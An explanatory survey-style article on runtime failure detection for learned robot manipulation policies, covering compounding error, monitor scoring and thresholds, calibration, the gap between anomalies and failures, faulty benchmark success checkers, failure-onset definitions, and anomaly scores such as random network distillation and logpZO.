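# Runtime failure detection for robot manipulation, and why detectors become overconfident outside their calibration range

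## How a robot policy runs and how a monitor watches it

Runtime failure detection means noticing that a robot's current attempt is going wrong while the robot is still working. Robot arms that run on learned control programs need it most, because nobody can list in advance all the ways such a program can fail. A second program, called a detector or monitor, follows each attempt and raises an alarm when the evidence of failure is strong enough. Engineers tune the monitor on a limited set of attempts, and a monitor that does well under those conditions can give confident but wrong answers when the lighting, objects, task or control program changes.

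### The policy

A robot arm placing a mug on a shelf is controlled by a program called a policy. The policy receives camera images, the robot's state (joint positions and whether the gripper is open or closed) and often a written instruction, and it outputs motor commands. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, from the start until the robot succeeds, fails or reaches the time limit.

Many current manipulation policies are trained by imitation learning. A person steers the arm through the task many times, and a neural network learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the recorded observations. The simplest version, which fits the data by ordinary supervised learning, is called behaviour cloning (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*).

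In demonstrations of the mug task, some people steer to the left of a kettle and some to the right, and a network that outputs the average of the two hits the kettle. Generative policies avoid this by learning a distribution over actions and sampling from it. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a usable motion remains. Flow matching learns a velocity field that carries the noise to an action, and Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, credit it with faster inference. But sampling can also cause failures, and Xu and colleagues list a poor random draw as a cause separate from unfamiliar input.

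A vision-language-action model, or VLA, extends the scheme to many tasks. Its developers start with a pretrained vision-language model, which already links images to words, add a component that outputs robot actions, and train the result on large robot datasets. A VLA can attempt tasks it never saw demonstrated, but it often fails. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for VLAs, reports success rates of up to 80 to 90% on tasks seen in training and 30 to 60% on new ones. VLAs also fail often on familiar test beds. On LIBERO-10, a simulated set of ten long tasks, *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates of 53.6% for OpenVLA and 80.4% for π0, two widely studied VLAs.

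These policies usually predict an action chunk, a short sequence of H future actions. The robot executes the first H′ actions, then the policy takes in new images and predicts again. If H is 16 and H′ is 8, consecutive predictions overlap by eight actions. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), builds a failure signal from this overlap, since two predictions for the same moment should agree. While the arm executes the H′ actions, it runs open-loop, meaning that no new image alters the commands. If the mug slips just after a chunk begins, the policy cannot respond until those actions end. A monitor that computes its score only when the policy predicts, as the SAFE detector does, cannot detect the slip until then either.

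### Why small errors grow

Suppose the gripper closes on the mug five millimetres off centre. The mug now hangs at an angle that no demonstration contains, so the next prediction is slightly worse, and the mug tilts further. This is compounding error. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, make it precise with two quantities. The on-expert error measures how far the policy's actions lie from the expert's on the states in the demonstrations. The trajectory error measures how far the robot strays from the expert's path when the policy is in control. Compounding is exponential if, over T steps and up to a constant factor,

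trajectory error ≥ C^T × on-expert error, for some C > 1.

With C = 1.05 and T = 100, the multiplier is about 130, so a policy can look nearly perfect on held-out demonstrations and still drift off course on the robot.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the physical system damps every disturbance exponentially fast and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Their argument uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the demonstrations do not reveal which system is the real one. A smooth, deterministic imitator that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of the two. If the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from expert demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in error. These are worst-case results on constructed systems, so they do not measure how often real robot arms fail this way.

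One remedy is DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which collects more expert actions on states that the learner itself reaches, so that the data include recoveries. Zhang and colleagues show that action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable in open loop, which is roughly true of an arm whose low-level controller tracks commanded positions. For systems that are not stable in open loop, they add noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations. Both of their proofs assume that the policy receives the exact state of the system, so the guarantees don't extend to a policy that works from camera images.

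### The monitor in four steps

A monitor's input may be the camera image, the proposed actions or values computed inside the policy's network. Liu and colleagues sort existing monitors into four families: those that measure departure from normal behaviour, those that measure uncertainty in the policy's actions, those that learn from labelled successes and failures, and those that use a pretrained language or vision-language model to judge whether the robot is failing.

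The monitor then reduces the signal to one number at each step, the failure score s_t. Higher values indicate stronger signs of failure, but the score need not be a probability. One version of the SAFE detector adds a value between 0 and 1 to the score at every step, so after fifty steps the score may be 30.

The monitor raises an alarm when s_t exceeds a threshold δ_t, which may stay constant or vary over the rollout. A varying threshold suits the mug task because grasping and carrying can produce different scores even in a successful rollout.

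The last step is responding to a detected failure. *SAFE* describes two responses, aborting the task or handing control to a person, and Liu and colleagues add replanning and switching to a fallback strategy. In *RoboBRIDGE* (2026), a modular robot-control framework, a light success check runs periodically, and only a confident report of failure halts the robot and starts a slower diagnosis that chooses the recovery. The check and diagnosis are separate because most control steps succeed and a full diagnosis at every cycle would delay the arm. The response also affects how disruptive a false alarm is, since calling a human operator is more disruptive than pausing for half a second.

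*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides safety measures into those applied at planning time, policy time and execution time, and places monitoring in the last group. An error from an earlier stage, such as a misread instruction, can have no visible effect until the robot touches something.

### Detecting a failure and predicting one

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) uses terms from software verification to distinguish retrospective monitors from predictive ones. A retrospective monitor uses only measurements up to the present, so it can detect that a mug has fallen. A predictive monitor also forecasts how the system will behave and checks the forecast for violations, so it can raise an alarm when the mug is about to fall.

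Liu and colleagues combined a visual detector with a predictor. The visual detector scores the current image. The predictor takes the current image and the proposed action chunk, estimates how the detector's internal representation of the scene will look after those actions, and scores that estimate. Only the predictor has the information to flag a chunk that would drive the mug into the edge of the shelf while the scene still looks fine. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the visual detector alone raised its first alarm on average 45% of the way through a failed rollout, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the very end. The average was 41% for the predictor alone and 33% for the two together. Part of the combined gain does not depend on prediction, because a monitor that raises an alarm when either of two scores crosses its threshold has two chances to raise it early.

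In practice, the boundary between detecting and predicting failure is less clear than the definitions suggest. Agia defines the detector's job as classifying whether the policy will fail if it continues to the end of its allotted time, which is a prediction. Yet in the same chapter, Agia lists as a limitation that the detectors catch failures as they occur and do not aim to predict them. *SAFE* trains on a single success or failure label per rollout, which doesn't mark when things went wrong. A high score in the first seconds of a rollout could therefore reflect a real warning sign, or merely a task on which the policy usually fails.

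### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that the arm attempts the mug task 100 times while the monitor runs. It succeeds 80 times and fails 20 times.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed rollouts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Successful rollouts | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of failed rollouts that the monitor flags, here 16/20 = 0.80. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of successful rollouts that it flags, here 4/80 = 0.05. Under Agia's rules, one alarm at any step flags the whole rollout, so a long task gives the monitor more opportunities for a false alarm than a short one.

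Plain accuracy misleads when successes outnumber failures. The monitor in the table classifies 92 of 100 cases correctly, but one that never raises an alarm would still get 80 right. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the TPR with the true-negative rate (1 − FPR). It is (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 0.875 for the monitor in the table and 0.5 for the one that never raises an alarm.

All these figures depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but also flags more successes. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies, so it doesn't depend on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, ignoring ties, and 0.5 is chance. With 20 failures and 80 successes there are 1,600 such pairs, and if the failed rollout scores higher in 1,440 of them,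 the AUROC is 0.90. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, it stays the same if a change in lighting adds 0.3 to every score, but a fixed threshold may then flag every rollout.

### Two meanings of calibration

Robotics papers use the word calibration for two operations. One is threshold calibration, which means using rollouts set aside to choose an alarm threshold that keeps false alarms below a target. Agia sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from 50 successful rollouts in each simulated task and ten in the real-world task. A common tool is conformal prediction, which bounds an error rate if new data resemble the data set aside.

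Probability calibration means that a monitor's stated probabilities match how often rollouts fail. If it gives 100 rollouts a 70% chance of failure, about 70 should fail. A monitor that gives 100 rollouts a 2% chance of failure is overconfident that they are safe if 15 of them fail. Expected calibration error summarizes the gaps between predicted and observed failure rates in one number.

A monitor's score can support a good threshold without being a probability, as with the summed SAFE score, which can reach 30. The wording in the literature can blur this distinction. *SAFE* describes declaring a failure "with nominal confidence" 1 − α, where α is the target false alarm rate. A bound on false alarms among successful rollouts does not determine how often an alarm is correct. In the table above, the FPR is 0.05, but only 16 of the 20 alarms are correct, which is 80% rather than 95%.

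Both operations depend on the calibration rollouts, which cover only certain tasks, scenes, hardware and policy versions. These conditions make up the calibration range. Outside it, the threshold, the probabilities, or both can be wrong.

### From force signatures to general-purpose policies

Early monitors served factory assembly, where a robot repeats one motion. The patent *Parts assembly using signature analysis* explains that a repeated process produces a repeated force waveform, called its signature, so a change in the waveform suggests a change in the process. Rodriguez, Bourne and colleagues (2010), in *Failure Detection in Assembly*, trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate successful from failed assemblies of an electronic product, and found that a cheap single-axis force sensor was enough. Di Lello, De Laet and Bruyninckx, in *Hierarchical Dirichlet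 Process Hidden Markov Models for abnormality detection in robotic assembly*, fitted separate models to three outcomes of a phone-assembly task: success, a metal shield not fully pressed in, and a missed socket. They had two examples of each error. Their monitor recognised both kinds of error with no false alarm on 15 successful test runs, but it could label only those two. Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017), in *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, trained their monitor without a list of errors. Their neural network learned to compress and reconstruct 17 sensor signals from normal runs of a robot that feeds a person, and the monitor treated a poor reconstruction as an anomaly. It reached an AUROC of 0.871, against 0.856 with four hand-designed features, though the 17-signal version also had 1,203 extra normal runs to learn from.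 The test still used a list of errors, as the researchers and participants produced twelve types of anomaly, including a collision with the utensil and a blocked view of the face.

Listing failures works when the motion is fixed and the parts are always the same, but neither is true of learned policies. Xu and colleagues ran one policy on one simple task, putting a square on a peg, and illustrated six different failures: the square slipped out early, slipped out late, stayed where it was, or ended up on the peg at one of three wrong tilts. A VLA can fail in several ways on each instruction it might receive. Agia adds that policies are sensitive to lighting, to the shape and position of objects and to the phrasing of the instruction, and concludes that designers may find the resulting failures impossible to anticipate. *SAFE* points out that collecting rollouts and training a new detector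 for each new task is impractical. A monitor for such a policy therefore has to recognise failures that nobody has specified in advance. Xu and colleagues model successful runs and treat departures from them as suspect, while *SAFE* looks for signs of failure that many tasks share.

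## Failure, anomaly and unfamiliar input, and how failures stay hidden

A monitor fitted to successful runs raises an alarm when the current run looks different from them. But a run can look different and still succeed, or look normal and fail. The alarm's usefulness for detecting failure depends on how strongly looking different correlates with failing.

### Three definitions

A rollout is a failure if the robot has not done what the instruction asked by the time limit. If the instruction is to put a mug on the shelf, a clumsy run that gets it there in time still counts as a success.

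An anomaly is a departure from a reference set of normal runs that is larger than the usual variation among them. What counts as an anomaly therefore depends on which runs are in the set and what the monitor measures.

An input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if it is unlike the data a particular model learned from. Which model matters because the same image may be familiar to a policy trained on many kitchens and unfamiliar to a monitor fitted to thirty runs at one table. Anomalies and unfamiliar inputs often coincide, but not always. If some demonstrators dropped the mug and picked it up again, a drop is familiar to the policy but still an anomaly relative to clean runs.

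In symbols, let y be 1 if the rollout fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let x_t be what the monitor measures at step t, R the reference runs, o_t the model's input and p the density of its training data. With cut-offs ε and κ,

failure: y = 1

anomaly at step t: distance(x_t, R) > ε

unfamiliar input at step t: p(o_t) < κ

The outcome y appears only in the first line, so an anomaly or an unfamiliar input can at most be evidence of failure.

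| | Rollout succeeds | Rollout fails |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the reference runs | The right mug stands on the shelf | The wrong mug stands neatly on the shelf |
| Looks different | A fly lands on the table; the tablecloth is new and the grasp is good | The mug slips out and breaks |

The fly is an anomaly and the tablecloth an unfamiliar input, and neither harms the task. The wrong mug is harder to detect. If its scores match those of a good run, no threshold can separate the two.

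The fly example comes from *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* by Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, who also measured the effect of confusing anomalies with failures. They ran a learned policy on a soldering task and labelled harmless anomalies, such as stray screws on the work surface, separately from failures, such as dropping the soldering iron. When they counted the harmless anomalies as normal, their anomaly detector's frame-level true-negative rate fell by 23%, even though its output was the same.

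*EqC* (2026), a paper on lifelong robot learning, labels rollouts strictly by outcome because a monitor that flags every unfamiliar scene would interrupt a policy that is working well. It adds that runs in ordinary setups often fail through contact slip, blocked views or accumulated control error.

### Failures that matter to the task

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Farid, Veer and colleagues, presents a detector that ignores harmless prediction errors. Suppose a self-driving car's software predicts that a neighbouring vehicle will stay in its lane. The prediction is equally wrong whether the vehicle turns into the car's path or away from it, but only a turn into the car's path is dangerous.

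The detector from Farid and colleagues compares costs, with higher costs for less safe situations. It samples predicted futures, computes the cost of each, and raises an alarm if the actual cost exceeds nearly all of them. Suppose the aim is to catch costs in the top tenth of the predicted distribution, and the alarm sounds only when the actual cost exceeds the highest of 20 sampled costs. A cost outside the top tenth then triggers a false alarm with probability at most 0.9^20, or about 12%. The matching bound on missed cases is 88%, because the two bounds always sum to one. Farid and colleagues report that both error rates were low in their experiments. The detector catches only harmful surprises, so it raises no alarm for dangers on the road that the software predicted.

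A VLA outputs actions without predicting their cost, so this test does not carry over directly. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) approximates relevance by scoring pairs of task-relevant objects, such as the gripper and the mug or the mug and the shelf, and weighting each pair by its importance at the current stage. On three real tasks, its monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, against 65.2% for the best baseline. A fly on the table should no longer affect the score, but the monitor could still miss a wrong mug if it stands on the shelf in the usual way.

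### Unfamiliarity and failure measured on the same rollouts

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) tested OpenVLA on the ten simulated tasks of LIBERO-Spatial. They altered the starting conditions in seven ways: background, camera viewpoint, wording of the instruction, lighting, image noise, object layout and the robot's starting pose. They ran each task from 20 altered starts for each kind of change, which gave 1,400 rollouts, of which 751 succeeded and 649 failed. The failure rate was 27.5% when the layout changed and 77.5% when the viewpoint changed. Every task had both successes and failures under every kind of change.

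The first part of Zhu and colleagues' system checks for unfamiliar input before the robot moves. A logistic regression takes the policy's averaged image and text features and estimates the probability that someone has altered the scene or the instruction. They trained it on nine of the ten tasks and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each task had been the test task. It separated the altered inputs from 500 unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.945.

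By the paper's counts, this shift detector flagged 1,184 of the 1,400 altered rollouts, including 604 of the 649 failures and 580 of the 751 successes. As a failure detector, it would therefore have a true-positive rate of 93% and a false-positive rate of 77%. The flag carries some information about failure, since 51% of the flagged rollouts failed, compared with 21% of the unflagged ones. But an operator couldn't use it to decide which of two unfamiliar runs to stop.

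The second part of the system estimates the risk of failure at each step from 53 numbers. Seven encode the predicted kind of change. Fourteen summarise the actions so far, including their size, how much they vary from step to step and how often the gripper switches between open and closed. The other 32 are a compressed average of the policy's internal representations from the tenth step onwards. The AUROC for predicting the outcome was 0.685 after 10 actions, 0.768 after 30 and 0.850 after 60. All 1,400 rollouts were still running at step 60, so the improvement comes from more evidence, not from a change in the sample.

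Without the internal representations, the figure after 60 actions was 0.791, and without the action features it was 0.834. A SAFE detector retrained on the same rollouts reached 0.806. The predicted kind of change alone gave 0.674, because some changes cause more failures than others. A predictor can improve its score using those differences without detecting anything about the run in progress. Mahato and Ren therefore call for tests on kinds of change absent from the monitor's training data (*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, 2026). Zhu and colleagues held out tasks, but their training data included all seven kinds of change.

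With a threshold of 0.5, the risk estimate at step 60 flagged 70.7% of failures and 12.5% of successes. If any earlier crossing also counts as an alarm, the figures rise to 83.5% and 50.7%. The system computes a risk only for inputs that its first part has flagged, so 45 eventual failures would have received no score. Zhu and colleagues point out that a missing score is not a prediction of success, but an operator who sees no warning could easily mistake it for one.

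### Evidence that the sensors or the monitor lose

Some failures stay hidden because the sensors do not record them. When a mug starts to slip, the movement often begins under the fingertip. *Robust Learning-Based Incipient Slip Detection using the PapillArray Optical Tactile Sensor* (2023) distinguishes incipient slip, in which parts of the contact surface slide while others stick, from gross slip, in which the whole surface slides. During incipient slip the object may not visibly move against the finger, so a sharper camera would not help, and a model that judges the run from video has the same limitation. Detecting this stage requires a touch sensor whose surface is elastic enough for one part to deform while another stays still.

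Different sensors also record different evidence about a failure. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses a failure after the run from images and the recorded motion of the arm and gripper. With both, the system placed the start of the failure within half a second of the annotated time in 71% of cases. Without the motion data, which show when the gripper's fingers opened, this fell to 31%. Without the images, which are needed to show what went wrong with the object, the share of failures assigned to the right category fell from 73% to 15%.

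A monitor can also discard evidence that the sensors recorded. Rolland and colleagues' detector compares each image with the closest moment in the demonstrations but ignores the order of the images. If the task is to press buttons in a set order and the robot presses them in the wrong order, each image may still closely match a moment in a correct run, so the detector can miss the error.

A robot's motion can look normal even when the task fails. Zhu and colleagues observed that after a missed grasp, a policy may command the arm to lift and carry as if it were holding the object. A monitor that tracks the arm's path could then record a successful delivery even though the gripper is empty.

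### Brief, slow and delayed errors

The decisive moment of a failure can be very short. If the gripper springs open and closes again within 0.2 seconds, a monitor that takes one image per second has a one-in-five chance of catching it open.

A slow error causes the opposite problem. If the mug slides by one millimetre per second and the camera takes ten images per second, consecutive images differ by a tenth of a millimetre. A monitor that compares each image with the previous one may never react, while one that compares each image with the mug's position at the moment of grasping has a five-millimetre shift to detect after five seconds. Stalls are also gradual. In one rollout that Zhu and colleagues examined, nothing looked wrong after 60 actions and the estimated risk was 42%, below the threshold. The robot then barely moved from about step 68 to step 180 and ran out of time.

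A fault in the dynamics, meaning a change in how commands turn into motion, can take time to become visible to a camera. If a worn joint makes an arm move 5% too slowly when it should travel at 10 centimetres per second, the arm lags by 5 millimetres after one second and by 2 centimetres after four. A camera-based monitor that reacts only to a 2-centimetre displacement therefore responds four seconds late, although the measured joint speed was wrong from the start. The fault may stay hidden for longer if the policy corrects the lag each time it takes in a new image.

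The visible effects of contact events can also be delayed. Dong and colleagues show a run in which the gripper lets go too early, at 13.7 seconds, but the spill only becomes visible at 16.4 seconds. For the 2.7 seconds in between, the gripper reading contains evidence of the failure while the image still looks normal.

### When the success check is wrong

A false success is a rollout that the robot logs as a success although the outcome is wrong. Everyone who relies on the log misses the failure, including the people who train and test monitors.

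Simulated benchmarks have the same problem. They use a short program called a checker to determine success from the state of the simulated scene. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the checkers of 142 tasks in three benchmarks. For each task, a language model compared the instruction with the checker's code and proposed up to four situations in which the two might disagree. It then built those situations in the simulator and ran the original checker on them. A separate model, which saw the images but not the code, judged whether the checker was wrong.

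The audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks. In 40 of the defects, the checker accepted a run that did not fulfil the instruction, which the paper calls a phantom success. In the other 21, it rejected a valid run, called a silent failure. Two human annotators confirmed every defect. The true number may be higher, since the audit could only find defects in situations that the language model proposed.

Some checkers relied on indirect signals. One tested whether the robot had sent the command to open its gripper, but not whether the fingers had let go, so it accepted an object that the gripper still held 21 centimetres above its stand. Another reported that the robot had pressed a bell when the gripper had only stopped above it. After Song and colleagues repaired the bell task's checker, the success rate of a policy called X-VLA on that task fell from 95% to 20%, and the VLA π0.5 lost all its successes.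 Another policy, LingBot-VA, kept all of its successes, so the faulty checker's effect depends on how a policy moves. Across whole benchmarks, the repairs changed at most 9.1% of the verdicts for any policy and did not change the policies' ranking.

Even a small share of wrong labels can seriously impair a failure detector. On the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, repaired checkers reversed 10.2% of the successes that the original checkers had credited to π0.5. Suppose an engineer sets an alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from 50 logged successes, but the five highest scores came from runs that really failed. The threshold then falls among the scores of those failures, so the monitor will miss many failures of the same kind, and nothing in the log will reveal the problem. Similarly, a monitor trained on outcome labels learns from false successes as examples of good runs.

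### How much of a false success the joints reveal

In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) asked which sensors provide enough evidence to show that a success label is wrong. In the title, a silent failure is one that the robot logs as a success, the reverse of Song and colleagues' usage. Bedi simulated two tasks on ALOHA, a two-armed robot. In cube transfer, one arm hands a cube to the other, and in peg insertion, the robot fits a peg into a socket.

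A scripted controller performed both tasks while Bedi varied the object's position, angle and friction, so the failures came from the physics rather than from edited labels. A simple check on the robot's own movement data determined whether the robot counted a run as a success, and the simulator's exact record of object positions determined whether it had actually succeeded. Bedi kept 500 runs per task that the robot had counted as successes, of which 238 transfers and 159 insertions had failed.

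Two classifiers were then tested on detecting the false successes. One used 39 summary statistics of the velocities of the arms' twelve joints. The other used three measurements from the final camera image: the object's horizontal position, vertical position and visible area. Each task's test set had 150 runs.

| Task | False successes found from joint data | False successes found from vision |
|---|---|---|
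| Cube transfer | 97% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | 65% | 94% |

In peg insertion, the percentages correspond to 31 and 45 of 48 false successes. With only 48 cases, the margin of error on the 65% is about 14 percentage points either way, which is smaller than the gap to vision. The joint-data classifier also rejected 19% of the true insertions, compared with 1% for vision.

Bedi warns that the joint-data results come from a single random seed, so they don't show how much they would vary between repetitions. The scripted controller also knows the peg's true position and steers towards it, so the arm's path reflects where the peg started, a pattern that a learned policy might not produce. Bedi adds that the cube-transfer failures changed the load on the arm, which makes them ordinary physical failures that a loose check had mislabelled.

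The simulator also added no sensor noise. In the first 100 steps of cube transfer, the average joint-velocity measure was 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones, a difference of only 0.001. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within each group, was still 0.99, so the spread must also have been about 0.001. It was this small because the simulator produces almost identical runs. Measurement noise with a spread of 0.01 would reduce d to about 0.1 and make the two groups almost indistinguishable. Noise would obscure the difference less in the next 100 steps, where the averages were further apart, at 0.2002 and 0.1929. Bedi treats 97% and 65% as optimistic upper bounds.

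The vision figures probably overstate how useful a camera would be, too. The classifier identifies the object by its colour in a clean simulated image, which is easier than doing so in a cluttered kitchen. It also uses the final image, so it can correct a label after the run but could not have stopped the robot during it.

### When does a slow slip begin?

To judge whether an alarm came early or late, an evaluator needs to know when the failure began. Researchers define this moment, called the failure onset, in different ways.

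Dong and colleagues define the onset of failure as the earliest departure from any valid way of completing the task, after which the run never gets back on course. In practice, their annotators mark the earliest action that commits the robot to the failure. *FailPatch* (2026) uses a vision-language model to mark the earliest visible mistake, even if the robot could still recover. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) uses the earliest observable moment when the robot's action causes a deviation that matters to the task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) places the onset at the point where the mistake is irreversible or the robot is clearly not correcting it. For slip, *SlipSense* (2026) uses a machine to pull the object through the gripper and marks the onset at 0.07 millimetres of movement.

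These rules give very different results for a slow slip. Suppose the gripper closes too weakly on the mug at 3 seconds. Part of the contact starts to slide at 4 seconds and the whole contact at 6 seconds, after which the mug sinks by one millimetre per second. A viewer can first see the movement at 8 seconds. By 11 seconds the arm can no longer prevent a drop, and the mug falls at 12 seconds.

| Rule for the onset | Onset in this example |
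|---|---|
| Earliest action that commits the robot to failure | 3 s, if the weak grip counts as that action |
| First sliding anywhere in the contact | 4 s |
| 0.07 mm of movement | 6.07 s |
| Earliest visible deviation | 8 s |
| The mistake is irreversible | 11 s |

*FORTE* (2025), a paper on touch sensing for delicate objects, also describes stick-slip, in which the object alternates between staying still and sliding. An annotator would have several possible start times for the slip to choose from.

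Two annotators can agree closely if they share a rule and can see the event it refers to. The six annotators who worked with Dong and colleagues had written rules for ten categories of failure and could inspect the gripper and arm data alongside the video, and their marks differed by 50 milliseconds on average. That figure may not hold for a slow slip between closed fingers, because an opening gripper has a sharp start in the data, while a slow slip may leave no sharp change in the gripper opening or the arm's path. Agreement also shows only that people applied the rule in the same way, and a different rule could have moved all their marks by several seconds.

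In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) record the uncertainty as an interval, from the earliest frame at which the failure may have begun to the frame by which it has certainly occurred. The target length is 10 to 40 frames, or half a second to two seconds at their simulation's 20 steps per second. The slip in the example would need a longer interval. One person marked all the intervals, so Li and colleagues could not estimate how well two annotators would agree.

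The definition Dong and colleagues use also depends on hindsight. A missed grasp is the onset of a failure if the robot never recovers, but part of a valid run if the second attempt works. The two runs can be identical at the moment of the miss, so a monitor that has to decide then cannot determine whether the robot will recover.

That helps explain why a monitor's first alarm is a poor guide to when a failure began. Dong and colleagues ran four runtime detectors on their recordings and took the first alarm as an estimate of the onset. Three detectors trained without onset labels came within half a second of the onset in fewer than 2% of failures. The fourth, trained on onset labels from the same collection of recordings, did so in 19%. Two of the detectors tended to fire early and another late, but shifting each detector's alarms by its typical error did not fix the estimates because the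 errors varied too much from run to run.

The choice of rule can also determine whether a monitor appears to predict failures. If the alarm for the slipping mug sounds at 9 seconds, it comes one second after the first visible deviation and two seconds before the mistake is irreversible. An evaluator who dates the failure from the first deviation would record a late detection, while one who dates it from when the mistake becomes irreversible would record an early warning.

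## Anomaly scores learned from successful runs

A monitor can learn what successful runs look like and treat large departures from them as signs of failure. It needs no examples of failure for training, which saves the work of provoking each failure, resetting the scene and labelling the result. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that provoking failures can also endanger the robot and its surroundings. Xu and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on one set of failures may not recognise new kinds.

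Designers have to assume that failing runs look different from successful ones in the signal the monitor measures. Xu and colleagues treat every failed rollout as out-of-distribution because the policy learned from successful demonstrations. But a robot can fail in a familiar scene or succeed in an unfamiliar one, and those cases are the hardest for this kind of monitor.

Training without failures still takes data. To set thresholds, Xu and colleagues used 747 to 989 successful rollouts for each simulated task with a flow-matching policy, and 14 to 30 on a real robot. Römer and colleagues used 50 in simulation and 10 on real robots. Both groups also needed failed rollouts to test their monitors.

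### Novelty of the observation

Random network distillation (RND) measures unfamiliarity with two neural networks. The first, g, has random weights that never change. The second, f, learns to reproduce g's output on observations from successful runs. For a new observation o, the failure score is

s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

The output of g is an arbitrary target for f to match, and f can match it reliably only on inputs similar to its training data. Suppose the successful runs contain many images of an upright mug in the gripper but none of a mug lying on its side. Then f and g give nearly the same output for a new image of the upright mug. Their outputs will usually differ for a mug on its side, because f was not trained on any such image.

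Römer and colleagues apply RND to the embedding (a list of numbers) that the policy's image encoder computes from the camera image. The encoder was trained together with the policy, so the embedding should leave out some details that don't affect the robot's actions. They report that RND worked significantly better on these embeddings than on the raw images. In the version that Xu and colleagues tested, the networks also receive the proposed actions, so an unusual action in an ordinary scene can raise the score.

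A second approach estimates how probable an observation is among successful runs. Xu and colleagues train a flow, the same type of model that turns noise into actions in a flow-matching policy, to link observations to standard Gaussian noise. To score a new observation o, they start at x₀ = o and follow the learned velocity field v to an end point z:

z = o + ∫₀¹ v(x_u, u) du

s(o) = ‖z‖²

Familiar observations should end up where Gaussian noise usually lies, and unfamiliar ones further out. In one simulated task, an observation consists of 274 numbers. The squared length of a standard Gaussian vector of that size averages 274, with a standard deviation of about 23. With a perfectly trained flow, a score of 280 would be ordinary and 400 extremely unusual.

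Xu and colleagues call this score logpZO. It differs from the log-density of the observation itself, which is

log p(o) = log p(z) + ∫₀¹ ∇·v(x_u, u) du

The integral accounts for how much the flow stretches or compresses space along the way, and it is hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions. logpZO leaves it out, so the score takes less compute and is more stable. It also ranked above the full density in the paper's tests.

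### Nine scores compared

Those tests were part of FAIL-Detect, a framework in which Xu and colleagues compared nine scores. Besides logpZO, the full density and RND, they included the curvature of the flow's paths, two estimates of a model's uncertainty, the smoothness of the planned motion, the distance to the nearest of 64 clusters of training observations, and STAC, which compares successive action predictions.

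The four simulated tasks were putting a square nut on a rod, moving a can to a bin, assembling a frame and passing a hammer between two arms. With flow-matching policies, each task had 1,000 test rollouts under normal conditions and 2,000 in which the camera moved up ten centimetres partway through. Moving the camera reduced the success rate from 90% to 63% on the nut task and from 98% to 84% on the can task. On a real two-armed robot, policies folded a towel or cleaned up a spill, with 20 or 50 test rollouts per condition.

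The logpZO score came first in 10 of 16 simulated comparisons and 5 of 12 on the real robot, and it was among the three fastest scores in seven of the eight simulated conditions. RND came first in four of the simulated comparisons. Picking the best score for each condition gave an average balanced accuracy of about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. A single score would do somewhat worse, because nobody can pick the best one for each condition before deployment.

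Half of these comparisons use a weighted accuracy that rewards alarms when failures are rare. It equals β × TPR + (1 − β) × TNR, where β is the share of successful rollouts and TNR is the true-negative rate. On the nut task without the camera bump, β is 0.90, so a monitor that flags every rollout would score 0.90. RND scored between 0.62 and 0.76 there, depending on the threshold. Ranking first on this metric is therefore weak evidence that an anomaly score separates failures from successes.

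Römer and colleagues reimplemented logpZO and tested it on five other tasks. On average, it flagged 55% of failures and 16% of successes. When it caught a failure, the alarm came 35% of the way through the maximum rollout length.

### A harmless change in the scene

The clearest evidence against novelty as a sign of failure comes from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). In its simulated Close Box task, two robots fold down the three lids of a box. With box sizes outside the range in the demonstrations, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. One monitor measured how far the policy's embedding of the scene lay from the embeddings in successful runs. It flagged every run, successful or not, and raised its first alarm after an average of 1.6 seconds in rollouts that can last 24 seconds. Replacing the policy's encoder with either of two general-purpose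 image encoders delayed the alarms but left the false-positive rate at 100%.

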